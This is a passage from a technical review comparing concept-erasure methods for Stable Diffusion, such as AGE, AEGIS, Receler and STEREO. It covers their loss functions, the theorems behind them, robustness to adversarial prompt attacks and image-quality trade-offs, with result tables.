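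The table gives some evidence that this effect is small. Both ImageNet lists have a better CLIP score and a slightly better FID on COCO captions than the filtered COCO list does. If naming COCO's own classes greatly inflated the scores, the COCO list should do better. But erasure is also less thorough in the models trained with ImageNet lists, which probably leaves them less damaged in general. The two datasets also share many objects, such as bananas, pizzas and umbrellas, so an ImageNet list isn't completely separate from the test.

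Zhang and colleagues argue that the list preserves ordinary content in general, and offer sample pictures of unlisted subjects as evidence. One sample shows a toilet, which is an odd choice because COCO has a class for toilets, though the filter may have removed it. The Picasso sample is more persuasive, since a list of objects seems to have preserved a painter's style. But there are only a few pictures, and most of their subjects are very different from the erased concepts.

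A better test would train AdvUnlearn once with each list and adjust $\gamma$ until the models had the same ASR. Each model would then generate images of objects on neither list, and a classifier would count how many objects it recognised in these images and in the base model's. The objects should range from close relatives of the erased concept to unrelated things, because the models may still generate recognisable images of unrelated things with almost any list.

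*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the close relatives. For each erased object, the method records the U-Net's cross-attention activations for prompts about the object, ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated controls. The candidates whose average activation is closest to the erased object's become its neighbours. The method then estimates overlap as the share of the object's activations that lie near some neighbour's. The overlap is 0.89 for dogs, whose neighbours include puppies and labradors, and 0.27 for castles, even though castles also have several neighbours.

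They also prove, under two assumptions about how activations relate to pictures, that robust erasure must disturb other concepts at least in proportion to this overlap. If the assumptions hold, even the best retain set can only reduce the damage to puppies when a developer erases dogs. Their experiments cover only object categories, so they don't show how well AdvUnlearn's list protects pictures of people when a developer erases nudity.

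### Searching for the most disturbed concept

If closely related concepts are most at risk, a training procedure could search for them instead of drawing prompts at random. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) first measured which concepts erasure disturbs. For each concept, they generated 200 images with the base model and 200 with the erased model, then calculated the average drop in CLIP score. Erasing "nudity" mainly affected "naked", "men", "women" and "person", and erasing "garbage truck" mainly affected "boat", "car" and "bus".

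In both cases the empty prompt and "a photo" changed very little. Several earlier methods protected only a neutral prompt like these to preserve everything else. This is unlikely to work well because, as the gradient above shows, a prompt that hardly changes adds hardly anything to the penalty. When Bui and colleagues erased "garbage truck", other concepts survived better if they protected "road" than if they protected the empty prompt. Protecting "person" had a similar benefit when they erased nudity.

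Their method, adversarial preservation, chooses the protected concept again before every update:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{c_a \in \mathcal{R}}\;\Big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_n)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_a) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_a)\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

The formula omits the noisy latent $x_t$ for brevity. The first term trains the model to produce for the erased concept $c_e$ what the base model produces for a neutral prompt $c_n$. The second penalizes changes to the output for one concept, $c_a$, from the set $\mathcal{R}$ of everything that should survive. The inner maximum selects the concept whose output has changed most so far, and the outer minimum updates the model to erase $c_e$ while restoring $c_a$. The adversarial step here chooses which concept to protect, whereas AdvUnlearn's searches for the prompt that best brings back the erased concept.

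Bui and colleagues search a fixed vocabulary of 3,000 common English words, because searching every possible concept would be too slow. They had first tried moving a vector freely from the embedding of "garbage truck", but it soon produced only backgrounds in the truck's colours. For each erased concept, they keep the 100 vocabulary words with the most similar text embeddings, or 50 for nudity, and give each word a weight. Two gradient steps adjust the weights, and the Gumbel-Softmax technique makes them select close to a single word while still letting gradients pass through.

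The shortlist is a weak point. Bui and colleagues found that text similarity predicts damage poorly. The empty prompt was the second most similar to "nudity", after "naked", yet it had the smallest drop in CLIP score. The shortlist may therefore miss a badly affected word whose embedding is dissimilar to that of the erased concept. The shortlist for nudity also contains "naked", "sex" and "breast". Because the rule doesn't exclude synonyms, the search could select "naked", one of the most disturbed words, and teach the model part of the erased concept again.

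A more thorough search probably wouldn't help either. With eight search steps instead of two, the share of retained objects that a classifier could recognise fell from 83% to 71%. In one run with "garbage truck", the protected word changed from "truck" to "title", then "morning" and finally "great". Bui and colleagues point out that the pictures for these words changed smoothly, so the search may be following something visual that the words don't capture. It is therefore hard to tell what the penalty is protecting.

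### Using the protected concept as the erasure target

The group's next method, AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure), also changes what replaces the erased concept. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time and generated 500 images of each class to see which classes the model could still produce.

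Erasing a concept mostly damaged related concepts. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but had little effect on most vehicles or buildings. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise warns that erasing a fine-grained concept may weaken adjacent categories. But oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which the base model already drew unreliably, got worse whichever concept was erased. Protecting only close relatives of the erased concept would therefore miss some of the concepts most at risk. Erasing nudity had little effect on the 25 classes, but none of them is a person.

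Bui and colleagues then varied the target, meaning the concept whose output replaces that of the erased one. A synonym caused the least damage but erased poorly. Unrelated targets did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best results came from close relatives that are not synonyms, such as a moving van for a garbage truck. AGE searches for such a target $c_t$ and protects it at the same time:

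$$\min_\theta\;\max_{c_t \in \mathcal{C}}\;\Big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_t)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_t)\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of candidates. The second term again favours concepts that erasure disturbs. The first term now also depends on $c_t$ and is small when $c_t$ resembles the erased concept, so the maximum tends to avoid synonyms, a safeguard that adversarial preservation lacks.

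Both methods took the same object test, in which they erase five of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes at once and try to retain the other five. The table gives averages over four such splits. "Erased" is the share of images in which a classifier's top five guesses omit the erased object, and "retained" is the share in which they include the retained object. UCE edits the cross-attention weights with a formula, and MACE trains a small add-on module for each concept.

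| Method | Erased | Retained | FID | CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% | 97.6% | 16.1 | 26.4 |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% | 17.9 | 24.5 |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% | 19.1 | 21.4 |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% | 16.9 | 24.9 |
| Adversarial preservation | 96.1% | 79.9% | 16.3 | 26.1 |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% | 16.1 | 26.0 |

AGE keeps nearly all of the retained objects, 16 points more than adversarial preservation. The two methods have nearly the same FID and CLIP score on COCO captions.

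For painters' styles the advantage is less clear. On prompts for retained artists, AGE has a CLIP score of 30.45 and adversarial preservation 30.13, both below UCE's 30.89 and MACE's 31.52. But UCE and MACE also leave more of the erased style, so none of the four is best at both erasing the target style and preserving the others.

### The candidate list still matters

Both methods need a vocabulary to search, but neither needs a hand-written retain set. Bui and colleagues tested several vocabularies, and their results make the two methods harder to compare.

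| Vocabulary | Adversarial preservation: erased / retained | AGE: erased / retained |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 common words | 95.60% / 82.96% | 87.68% / 85.40% |
| CLIP's tokens | 94.80% / 87.20% | 84.96% / 87.56% |
| ImageNet classes | Not reported | 93.48% / 94.40% |
| Words suggested by ChatGPT | Not reported | 41.84% / 96.49% |

With the same vocabulary, AGE retains at most 2.4 points more than adversarial preservation and erases 8 to 10 points less. These gaps are approximate because the two experiments may have used different splits of the classes. Even so, much of AGE's lead in the main test probably comes from its ImageNet vocabulary, since adversarial preservation used the common words there.

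The candidates in the ChatGPT list were too close to the erased concepts. For "church", the search selected "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". Retention was almost perfect, but the erased objects still appeared in more than half of the images. Some of this is relearning, and some occurs because AGE uses the same words as targets, so a request for a church produces a chapel. The first term can't keep the search away from synonyms when the list contains little else.

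The ImageNet vocabulary also has the overlap problem, because the retained test objects are ImageNet classes. A larger experiment suggests that overlap isn't the whole explanation. Bui and colleagues erased 25 classes at once and tested 75 others. AGE retained 91.8% with either the ImageNet vocabulary or a short hand-made list of related words such as "dog", "car" and "instrument". With the common words it retained 73.9%, close to ESD's 72.1%. As with AdvUnlearn's four lists, the lists that retained more also erased less, at 65.6% and 68.6%, compared with 80.2% for the common words.

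For nudity, the FID is 15.52 with adversarial preservation and 14.20 with AGE, compared with 17.14 for ESD. The first two scores are below the 16.1 given for the base model in the object test, so the models drawing everything as before can't alone explain them. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector found nudity in 1.70% of images with adversarial preservation and 1.53% with AGE, compared with 2.36% for ESD.

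Those rates come from ordinary prompts, and neither paper reports an ASR under optimised attacks, which often succeed against ESD despite its low rate on ordinary prompts. Protecting concepts close to nudity could make it easier for an attacker to recover nudity. Attacking models trained with and without the search, but with the same erasure loss, would show whether the better retention reduces robustness.

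## AEGIS: protecting the model without retained prompts

Li and colleagues tested AGE against UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack missing from the tests of AGE. With nudity erased, AGE had a higher ASR than ESD (90.14% against 73.24%) but a better FID (16.79 against 18.18). This fits the worry about protecting concepts close to nudity, although AGE also differs from ESD in its target.

AEGIS, which Li and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, needs neither a retain set nor a vocabulary to search. It limits how far the weights move from those of the base model, which they claim improves both robustness and retention.

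### Erasing one word leaves the rest of its class

AEGIS builds on Li and colleagues' comparison of noise predictions for words related to nudity. After ESD erased "nudity", the predictions for that word and "naked" changed substantially, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed much less. Li and colleagues conclude that much of the class of nudity-related concepts remains in the model, where an adversarial prompt can elicit it.

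They also prove a lower bound on how far erasure moves a prediction. Let $\Delta$ be the squared distance between the base model's prediction for the erased word and the target prediction, and let $\delta$ be the erasure loss that remains after training. If $\delta < \Delta$, the model's prediction for the word must have moved by a squared distance of at least

$$\big(\sqrt{\Delta}-\sqrt{\delta}\,\big)^2.$$

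This follows from the triangle inequality. It guarantees a change for the word in the training prompt but not for "erotic", so the problem they describe can occur even when the ESD loss is low.

*A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) provides some independent support for the diagnosis. It proposes diversified versions of existing erasure methods. When the erased concept was nudity, the diversified versions of ESD, UCE and adversarial preservation resisted the Ring-A-Bell attack better than the originals. The diversified version of AGE performed similarly to the original or slightly worse at low detection thresholds, and better at high ones.

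### An erasure target that moves during training

AEGIS keeps ESD's target, a reflection through the prediction for the empty prompt, but replaces the concept's name in it with an optimised embedding $c'$, which Li and colleagues call the adversarial erasure target. They look for the $c'$ that minimises

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,c') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_e)\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,c_e)\rVert_2^2.$$

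The first term draws $c'$ towards whatever the model in training now predicts for the erased word, and the second keeps it near the original concept. The search takes one gradient step per iteration and continues from the previous result. AEGIS also trains against an adversarial prompt $c^*$, as AdvUnlearn does, so the erasure loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \Big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2.$$

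Suppose that predictions lie on a line, with the empty prompt at 0 and "nudity" at 1, and that the adversarial prompt behaves like the plain word. ESD's target at $\eta = 1$ would stay at −1 throughout training. The best $c'$ would be halfway between 1 and the model's current prediction, so AEGIS's target would start at −1 and rise to −0.5 by the time the prediction reached 0. Training would settle with the prediction and the target both at −1/3.

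In this simplified case, AEGIS moves the prediction less than ESD does, so any extra robustness would have to come from the direction of the change rather than its size. Real predictions have thousands of dimensions, and the search may find parts of the class that the word "nudity" does not cover. Li and colleagues believe that $c'$ approximates the centre of the class. The formula does not refer to the other words, so the evidence for this is indirect. For all five words, adversarial prompts produced predictions further from the original word's after training with $c'$.

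Adding the optimised target to ESD, without training on adversarial prompts, lowered ASR from 76.05% to 26.06%. Without an attack, the rate on the test prompts fell from 20.42% to 6.38%.

### A penalty on distance from the original weights

In place of a retain set, AEGIS uses the retention loss

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2,$$

which is zero for the base model and grows as any weight changes. The idea is older than concept erasure. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, trace it to L2-SP, a 2018 method for adapting a trained network to a new task without losing its general abilities.

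This loss and AdvUnlearn's penalty restrict different things. For a small change in the weights $d = \theta - \theta_0$, AdvUnlearn's penalty is approximately

$$d^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\big[J_{\tilde c}^\top J_{\tilde c}\big]\,d,$$

where $J_{\tilde c}$ holds the derivatives of the prediction for the listed prompt $\tilde c$. A change that leaves the listed prompts alone costs nothing, even if it ruins an unlisted one. AEGIS in effect replaces the matrix in the middle with a multiple of the identity, so every direction in weight space costs the same. No prompt is left out, and the model can't relearn the erased concept from a badly chosen one. But the loss cannot tell a harmless change from an equally large change that damages many pictures.

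Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give evidence that weight distance matters. They erased twelve painting styles or twelve objects, either one after another or all together. After the first erasure, both procedures had moved the weights about equally far. As the number grew, the distance rose sharply when they erased concepts in sequence, and the model lost its ability to draw other things. When they erased the concepts together, the distance stayed nearly constant and retention was much better. They also bound the change in a loss $L$ on retained concepts:

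$$\lvert L(\theta)-L(\theta_0)\rvert \le \lVert\nabla L(\theta_0)\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The bound works in one direction only. A small distance guarantees little damage, but a large distance may or may not do harm.

The same experiments suggest that general penalties on weight change are much less effective at preserving concepts closely related to the erased ones. The penalties helped most with concepts of a different kind, such as objects after styles were erased, and retention worsened as a concept's text embedding became more similar to the erased one's. Bui and colleagues had found text similarity a poor guide to damage, so this relationship may depend on the concepts involved. Lee and colleagues got better results by keeping updates orthogonal to directions associated with related concepts,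 but this requires a list of those concepts, which AEGIS was designed to avoid.

### Correcting the update when the gradients conflict

Erasure and retention often require opposite changes to the weights. *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that the gradients of the two losses "usually conflict", so a step that lowers one loss raises the other. Li and colleagues found the same conflict in many iterations of their training.

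Write $g_e$ for the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r$ for the gradient of the retention loss, which here is simply $\theta - \theta_0$. If $\langle g_e, g_r\rangle \ge 0$, AEGIS uses $g_e$ unchanged. If the inner product is negative, it uses

$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert_2^2}\,g_r, \qquad 0\le\omega\le 1.$$

The fraction measures how much of the erasure gradient lies along the retention gradient, and $\omega$ sets how much of that part to remove.

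A model with only two weights shows the effect. Let the original weights be $(0,0)$ and the current ones $(1,0)$, so that $g_r = (1,0)$, and let $g_e = (-1,1)$. Training subtracts the gradient, so an uncorrected step with a learning rate of 0.1 would move the weights to $(1.1,-0.1)$ and increase their distance from the original from 1 to about 1.105. The inner product is −1, so the gradients conflict. At full strength, $\omega = 1$, the corrected gradient is

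$$(-1,1) - (-1)\,(1,0) = (0,1).$$

The step now leads to $(1,-0.1)$, which is about 1.005 from the original weights. To first order, this distance hasn't changed. The increase of 0.005 comes from the square of the step size, and such increases can add up over many steps. Erasure also slows down, because the expected drop in its loss is proportional to $\langle g_e,\hat g\rangle$, which falls from 2 to 1.

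The correction can stop the weights from moving further from their original values, but it never moves them back. When the gradients agree, AEGIS adds no retention term. Some conflict between the gradients is almost inevitable, though, because training starts at the original weights and erasure has to change them.

The formula also predates AEGIS. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction*, used it in DoCo, a concept erasure method whose $g_r$ comes from a training loss on retained material. A conflict in DoCo therefore means that the step would make the model worse at drawing some of that material, while in AEGIS it means only that the weights would move further from their original values. Huang and colleagues had already combined the correction with weight distance and an adjustable $\omega$, for image classification and for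 answering questions about images.

Li and colleagues start $\omega$ at 0, so that erasure comes first, and say it grows when conflicts appear. The published update rule does not clearly have this effect. It changes $\omega$ by 0.1 at a time to lower the erasure loss, and a weaker correction usually lowers that loss faster. In the two-weight example, a second erasure gradient of $(-1,1)$ would reduce $\omega$ by 0.1, or leave it at 0. For $\omega$ to rise, the inner product has to change sign between consecutive steps. Noisy gradients may cause enough sign changes, and the released code may differ from the formula.

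### What the theorems establish

Li and colleagues support the correction with two theorems. The first is that corrected training, with a small enough learning rate, either reaches a minimum of the erasure loss or stops where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The theorem assumes that the erasure loss is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a neural network's loss is not convex, and they present the theorems there as guidance for the design.

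Part of the argument holds without convexity. If the curvature of the loss is at most $L$, a step along $\hat g$ with a learning rate below $2/L$ lowers the loss, because $\langle g_e,\hat g\rangle \ge \lVert\hat g\rVert_2^2$. But this applies only to a plain gradient step on a fixed loss. AEGIS changes the adversarial prompt and the target at every iteration, so a step that lowers the current loss may raise the next one. It also uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the step is generally no longer orthogonal to $g_r$.

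The correction in AEGIS can slow erasure, even to first order, although the appendix argues that it never does. In the example, the formula gives $(0,1)$, which halves the rate of erasure from 2 to 1. The appendix's claim is true of a different update, which removes from $g_r$ the part that opposes $g_e$ and adds the rest to $g_e$. That update would be $(-0.5,1.5)$ in the example, and it would keep the full rate of 2 while the weights continued to move outward.

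The second theorem, on retention, is that a corrected step leaves $\mathcal{L}_r$ no higher than an uncorrected one would. One of its conditions cannot hold in AEGIS. The curvature of $\mathcal{L}_r$ must be at least 2 divided by the learning rate, or 200,000 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but it is 1 in every direction. The conclusion still holds for a plain gradient step, because the correction only removes movement that would increase $\mathcal{L}_r$. However, $\mathcal{L}_r$ measures distance between weights, so the theorem does not show that the model generates retained concepts any better.

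### Results on two versions of Stable Diffusion

The case for AEGIS therefore rests on its experiments. Li and colleagues tuned the U-Net and attacked the model with UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and Ring-A-Bell. P4D optimises a prompt as an embedding and maps it to real tokens. Ring-A-Bell averages the differences between prompts with and without the concept, then searches for wording that matches the average. The team measured FID and CLIP score using 10,000 COCO captions.

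| Model | Erased concept | ASR, P4D | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | None | 100% | 100% | 83.10–100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| 1.4 | Nudity | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 | 0.303 |
| 1.4 | Van Gogh | 36% | 12% | 10% | 17.25 | 0.310 |
| 1.4 | Church | 28% | 6% | 8% | 19.06 | 0.305 |
| 2.1 | None | 96.48–100% | 97.18–100% | 80.28–100% | 16.15 | 0.315 |
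| 2.1 | Nudity | 35.92% | 26.76% | 12.68% | 17.08 | 0.309 |
| 2.1 | Van Gogh | 40% | 28% | 22% | 16.68 | 0.309 |
| 2.1 | Church | 34% | 16% | 24% | 16.69 | 0.309 |

The nudity result on version 1.4 is the best evidence for AEGIS. None of the ten other methods compared, including Receler and STEREO, has a lower ASR under any of the three attacks. SalUn comes closest under UnlearnDiffAtk, with an ASR of 11.27%, or about four more successful prompts, but its FID is 33.62. The four methods with a better FID than AEGIS all have an ASR of at least 64%. AEGIS lowers the CLIP score by 0.008 from the base model's, while AdvUnlearn on the text encoder lowers it by 0.021.

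For the other concepts, AEGIS's advantage depends on which version of AdvUnlearn it is compared with. AEGIS performs much better than AdvUnlearn in the AEGIS paper's own tables, but the nudity ASR listed there for AdvUnlearn, 64.79%, matches that of the weaker U-Net version. For the text-encoder version, Zhang and colleagues had already reported ASRs of 2% for Van Gogh and 6% for churches, with slightly better FIDs than AEGIS. One practical advantage of AEGIS over that version is that restoring the original text encoder does not undo the erasure, because the changes are in the U-Net.

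Erasing churches with AEGIS raises FID from 16.70 to 19.06, more than three times the rise for nudity. With AdvUnlearn on the text encoder, erasing nudity raises FID more than erasing churches does. It is unclear why the order changes. On version 2.1, erasing churches with AEGIS raises FID by only 0.54.

Retention also varies across the other objects. Li and colleagues write that FID stays within 2% of the base model's after erasing garbage trucks, parachutes or tench, but their table shows increases of about 19%, 6% and 3%. The FIDs for parachutes and tench, 17.78 and 17.26, are identical to those Zhang and colleagues reported for AdvUnlearn. Two exact matches between separately trained models are unlikely, so one or both may be copying errors.

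AEGIS is less robust on version 2.1 than on version 1.4, under every attack and for all three concepts. ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk is about three times as high, but still less than half of AdvUnlearn's 58.45% in the same test. Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model's different text encoder and training data produce more entangled concepts, but they do not measure this. For churches, a simpler explanation is that the same training erased less, since ASR rose from 6% to 16% while most of the damage to FID disappeared. That explanation doesn't fit nudity, because erasing it raised FID slightly more on version 2.1 than on 1.4.

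Unlike CCE, none of the three attacks learns a new word. CCE was much more effective against AdvUnlearn than UnlearnDiffAtk was. AEGIS may also be more vulnerable to CCE than to UnlearnDiffAtk, since its training attack also resembles UnlearnDiffAtk.

### Which part does the work

Li and colleagues removed or altered one part of AEGIS at a time and erased nudity from version 1.4 again:

| Version | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
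|---|---|---|---|
| Full AEGIS | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.305 |
| COCO retain data instead of the weight penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 | 0.295 |
| No gradient correction | 26.24% | 19.84 | 0.284 |
| No optimised target | 52.11% | 17.54 | 0.305 |
| Correction at full strength throughout | 14.08% | 17.31 | 0.308 |

The optimised target accounts for most of the robustness. Without it, ASR rises by almost 44 points, while FID and CLIP score hardly change. This is unusual in this literature, where a large gain in robustness normally comes with visible damage. The target must change what the model learns to do with the erased concept, because training harder against the old target would be expected to lower utility too.

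The case for avoiding retain data is weaker. Replacing the weight penalty with COCO object prompts allows about two more successful attacks, raises FID by 0.72 and lowers CLIP score by 0.010. The CLIP drop is the most noticeable of these changes, but it was measured with a single list of prompts, and AdvUnlearn's results varied a great deal between lists. The weight penalty does save time, because it needs no extra predictions for retained prompts. Li and colleagues measured about two hours of training for AEGIS on one RTX A6000, compared with one hour for ESD and 5.4 hours for the fast version of AdvUnlearn.

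Removing the gradient correction worsens all three scores, which suggests that the correction does more than trade erasure against retention. But the correction also sets the weight on the retention loss at each step, so removing it means choosing a fixed weight, and the table reports results for only one. Testing several fixed weights would show how much of the benefit comes from the geometry and how much from a better weight.

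With the correction at full strength from the start, FID and CLIP score both improve slightly but about eight more attacks succeed, which is the usual trade-off. In Li and colleagues' table, the adjustable $\omega$ is better only for robustness, although they describe it as better for both robustness and retention.

An earlier test in the same paper makes it less certain what each part of AEGIS contributes. AdvUnlearn reached an ASR of 5.63%, lower than that of the full AEGIS method, when it used the optimised target without AEGIS's weight penalty or gradient correction. The paper gives no FID or CLIP score for this model. If its utility were close to that of AEGIS, a developer could get the same benefit by using the optimised target in AdvUnlearn and keeping AdvUnlearn's retain set.

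## Receler, STEREO and S-GRACE: limiting what fine-tuning changes

AEGIS penalises all changes to the weights equally. Receler, STEREO and S-GRACE are more selective. Receler limits which regions of an image the erasure may alter, STEREO changes what the model learns to generate in place of the erased concept, and S-GRACE holds the text encoder's output steady for a short list of words. All three papers work mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and report CLIP scores multiplied by 100, so the base model scores about 31.3.

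### Receler: small modules and an attention mask

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves every weight of the base model unchanged. It inserts a module, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer of the U-Net, where the prompt influences the image. Each eraser adds a correction to the layer's output. Together the erasers have 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. Training uses the same target as ESD and alternates with a search for adversarial prompts.

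Small modules can still do a lot of damage, since a correction in every layer can alter every image. Huang and colleagues therefore add a regularizer that confines the corrections to the part of the image showing the erased concept. Each location in a cross-attention layer has a weight for each word of the prompt. The method averages the weights for the concept's name over several middle layers and builds a mask $M$, which is 1 where the average reaches a threshold and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is

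$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert o^l \odot (1-\tilde M)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $o^l$ is the eraser's output in layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, $\tilde M$ is the mask resized to fit the layer, and $\odot$ multiplies the two location by location. When the concept is "airplane", a correction on the plane costs nothing, but a correction in the sky around it adds to the loss.

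This penalty uses no retained prompts, so its only examples of what to preserve are the backgrounds of images generated from the erased concept's name. After airplanes are erased, for example, a kitchen will be unaffected only if the erasers have learned to do nothing wherever the image does not look like an airplane. They could plausibly learn this for objects, but it is less clear that they could for a painter's style, because the model's attention to "Van Gogh" may cover the whole image and leave almost nothing outside the mask. For nudity, the mask should cover the body, so the penalty would not protect it, even though the model still has to draw clothed bodies correctly.

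Huang and colleagues used 30,000 COCO captions to measure how erasing nudity with Receler affects image quality and prompt fidelity. Receler had an FID of 14.10, compared with 14.27 for the base model, and a CLIP score of 31.02, compared with 31.32. ESD had an FID of 15.31 and a CLIP score of 30.24 in the same test. Against Receler, P4D attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time and Ring-A-Bell attacks 1.1%, compared with 54.3% and 55.8% against ESD.

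Receler's object tests erased the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, one class per model. Each model then generated 50 images of each of the other nine classes. An object detector found the right object in an average of 82.1% of these images, compared with 87.9% for the base model and 75.9% for ESD. The erased object appeared in 17.6% of images with Receler and 39.9% with ESD when prompts for it were paraphrased. Under P4D, Receler's ASR averaged 13.7%.

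Retention varied widely depending on which class was erased. Erasing airplanes lowered it from 88.8% to 88.4%, but erasing dogs lowered it from 87.4% to 74.7%. Five of the nine classes retained in the dog test are other animals, which probably explains much of the loss. UCE retained 82.2% after erasing dogs.

The COCO scores come from the nudity model and the detection rates from the object models, so the near-perfect FID and the loss of retained objects do not describe the same model. The ablation, which removes parts of the method, also uses the object test:

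| Trained weights | Regularizer | Adversarial prompts | Erased object appears | Retained objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | No | No | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Erasers | No | No | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Erasers | Yes | No | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Erasers | No | Yes | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| Erasers | Yes | Yes | 17.6% | 82.1% |

When training includes adversarial prompts, the regularizer raises retention by 5.9 points, more than switching to small modules does. It also makes the erased object appear less often, whereas under a simple trade-off, restricting the erasers would make erasure harder. One possible reason is that erasers kept from altering the background have to respond to the object itself, which looks the same whether the prompt calls it a "jet" or an "airplane".

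Adversarial training lowers retention by 1.2 points without the regularizer but raises it by 2.3 points with it. Each retention figure is an average over about 4,500 images, so random variation between images could explain the 1.2-point loss but is unlikely to explain the 5.9-point gain.

### STEREO: search first, then erase once

Adversarial training updates the same model repeatedly, so the damage can accumulate. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024; published at CVPR 2025) avoids this by using adversarial training only to find adversarial prompts.

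In its first stage, STEREO erases the concept from the U-Net and then learns an embedding for a new word that makes the erased model draw the concept again. This technique, textual inversion, is also the basis of the CCE attack. STEREO then erases the concept again with the new word included, learns another word, and repeats the cycle. At the end of the stage, it discards the damaged model and keeps only the learned words, two of them in the main experiments.

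The second stage starts from the original weights and fine-tunes them once. To hold other content in place, it uses anchor prompts, which are 200 sentences by GPT-4 that put the erased concept in varied settings, such as "parachute in the sky". Let $\Delta(p) = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,p) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\varnothing)$ be the direction in which a prompt moves the base model's prediction. Given the concept's name or one of the learned words, the model learns to predict

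$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\varnothing) + (\eta-1)\Big[\Delta(p_a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta(p_i^*)\Big],$$

where $p_a$ is a randomly chosen anchor, $p_i^*$ are the $K$ adversarial prompts and $\eta = 2$. The formula leaves out a step that splits each $\Delta$ into two components and rescales one of them.

Suppose a prediction has two coordinates, one for parachutes and one for sky. The anchor's direction is $(1,1)$ and the adversarial prompts' direction is $(1,0)$, so the bracket equals $(0,1)$, which gives the model an ordinary scene to draw, a sky without a parachute. Without the anchor, the bracket would be $(-1,0)$, the opposite of a parachute, which is ESD's target at its usual strength.

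The subtraction works neatly only if the concept and its setting contribute separately to the prediction. One of the nudity anchors describes a nude figure in a field of tall grass. If a learned word stands for a whole nude person, subtracting it removes the person along with the nudity. For Van Gogh, the anchors are titles of his paintings, so the subtraction should remove his style but keep the paintings' subjects.

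AdvUnlearn's retain set excludes prompts likely to bring out the erased concept, but every STEREO anchor contains it. The subtraction is supposed to prevent the model from relearning the concept. Srivatsan and colleagues criticise AdvUnlearn for needing curated external data, though their own list has 200 sentences, compared with AdvUnlearn's 243 prompts. Their loss has no term for unrelated prompts, which benefit only because the erasure is less destructive.

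They tested nudity with 95 prompts from I2P, a collection of real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. For Van Gogh and tench they generated 500 images each under CCE:

| Erased concept | Method | ASR, CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 68–97.2% | 14.13 | 31.33 |
| Nudity | AdvUnlearn | 66.31% | 15.84 | 29.27 |
| Nudity | STEREO | 4.21% | 15.70 | 30.23 |
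| Van Gogh | AdvUnlearn | 51.80% | 14.45 | 31.03 |
| Van Gogh | STEREO | 17.00% | 16.19 | 30.76 |
| Tench | AdvUnlearn | 91.00% | 14.70 | 30.93 |
| Tench | STEREO | 9.78% | 16.49 | 30.57 |

The main text does not specify which captions or how many images were used to compute the FID and CLIP scores. The base model's scores are very close to those Huang and colleagues measured on 30,000 COCO captions.

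For nudity, STEREO is much more robust than AdvUnlearn under CCE and also has better utility. The methods are about equal under the two prompt attacks, with ASRs of 4.21% and 3.40% under UnlearnDiffAtk and 2.10% and 0% under Ring-A-Bell. For Van Gogh and tench, STEREO's FID is about 1.8 points worse than AdvUnlearn's. These results suggest that defending against CCE, where AdvUnlearn is weak, reduces image quality. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a rival method, likewise says that STEREO defends against CCE but reduces image quality.

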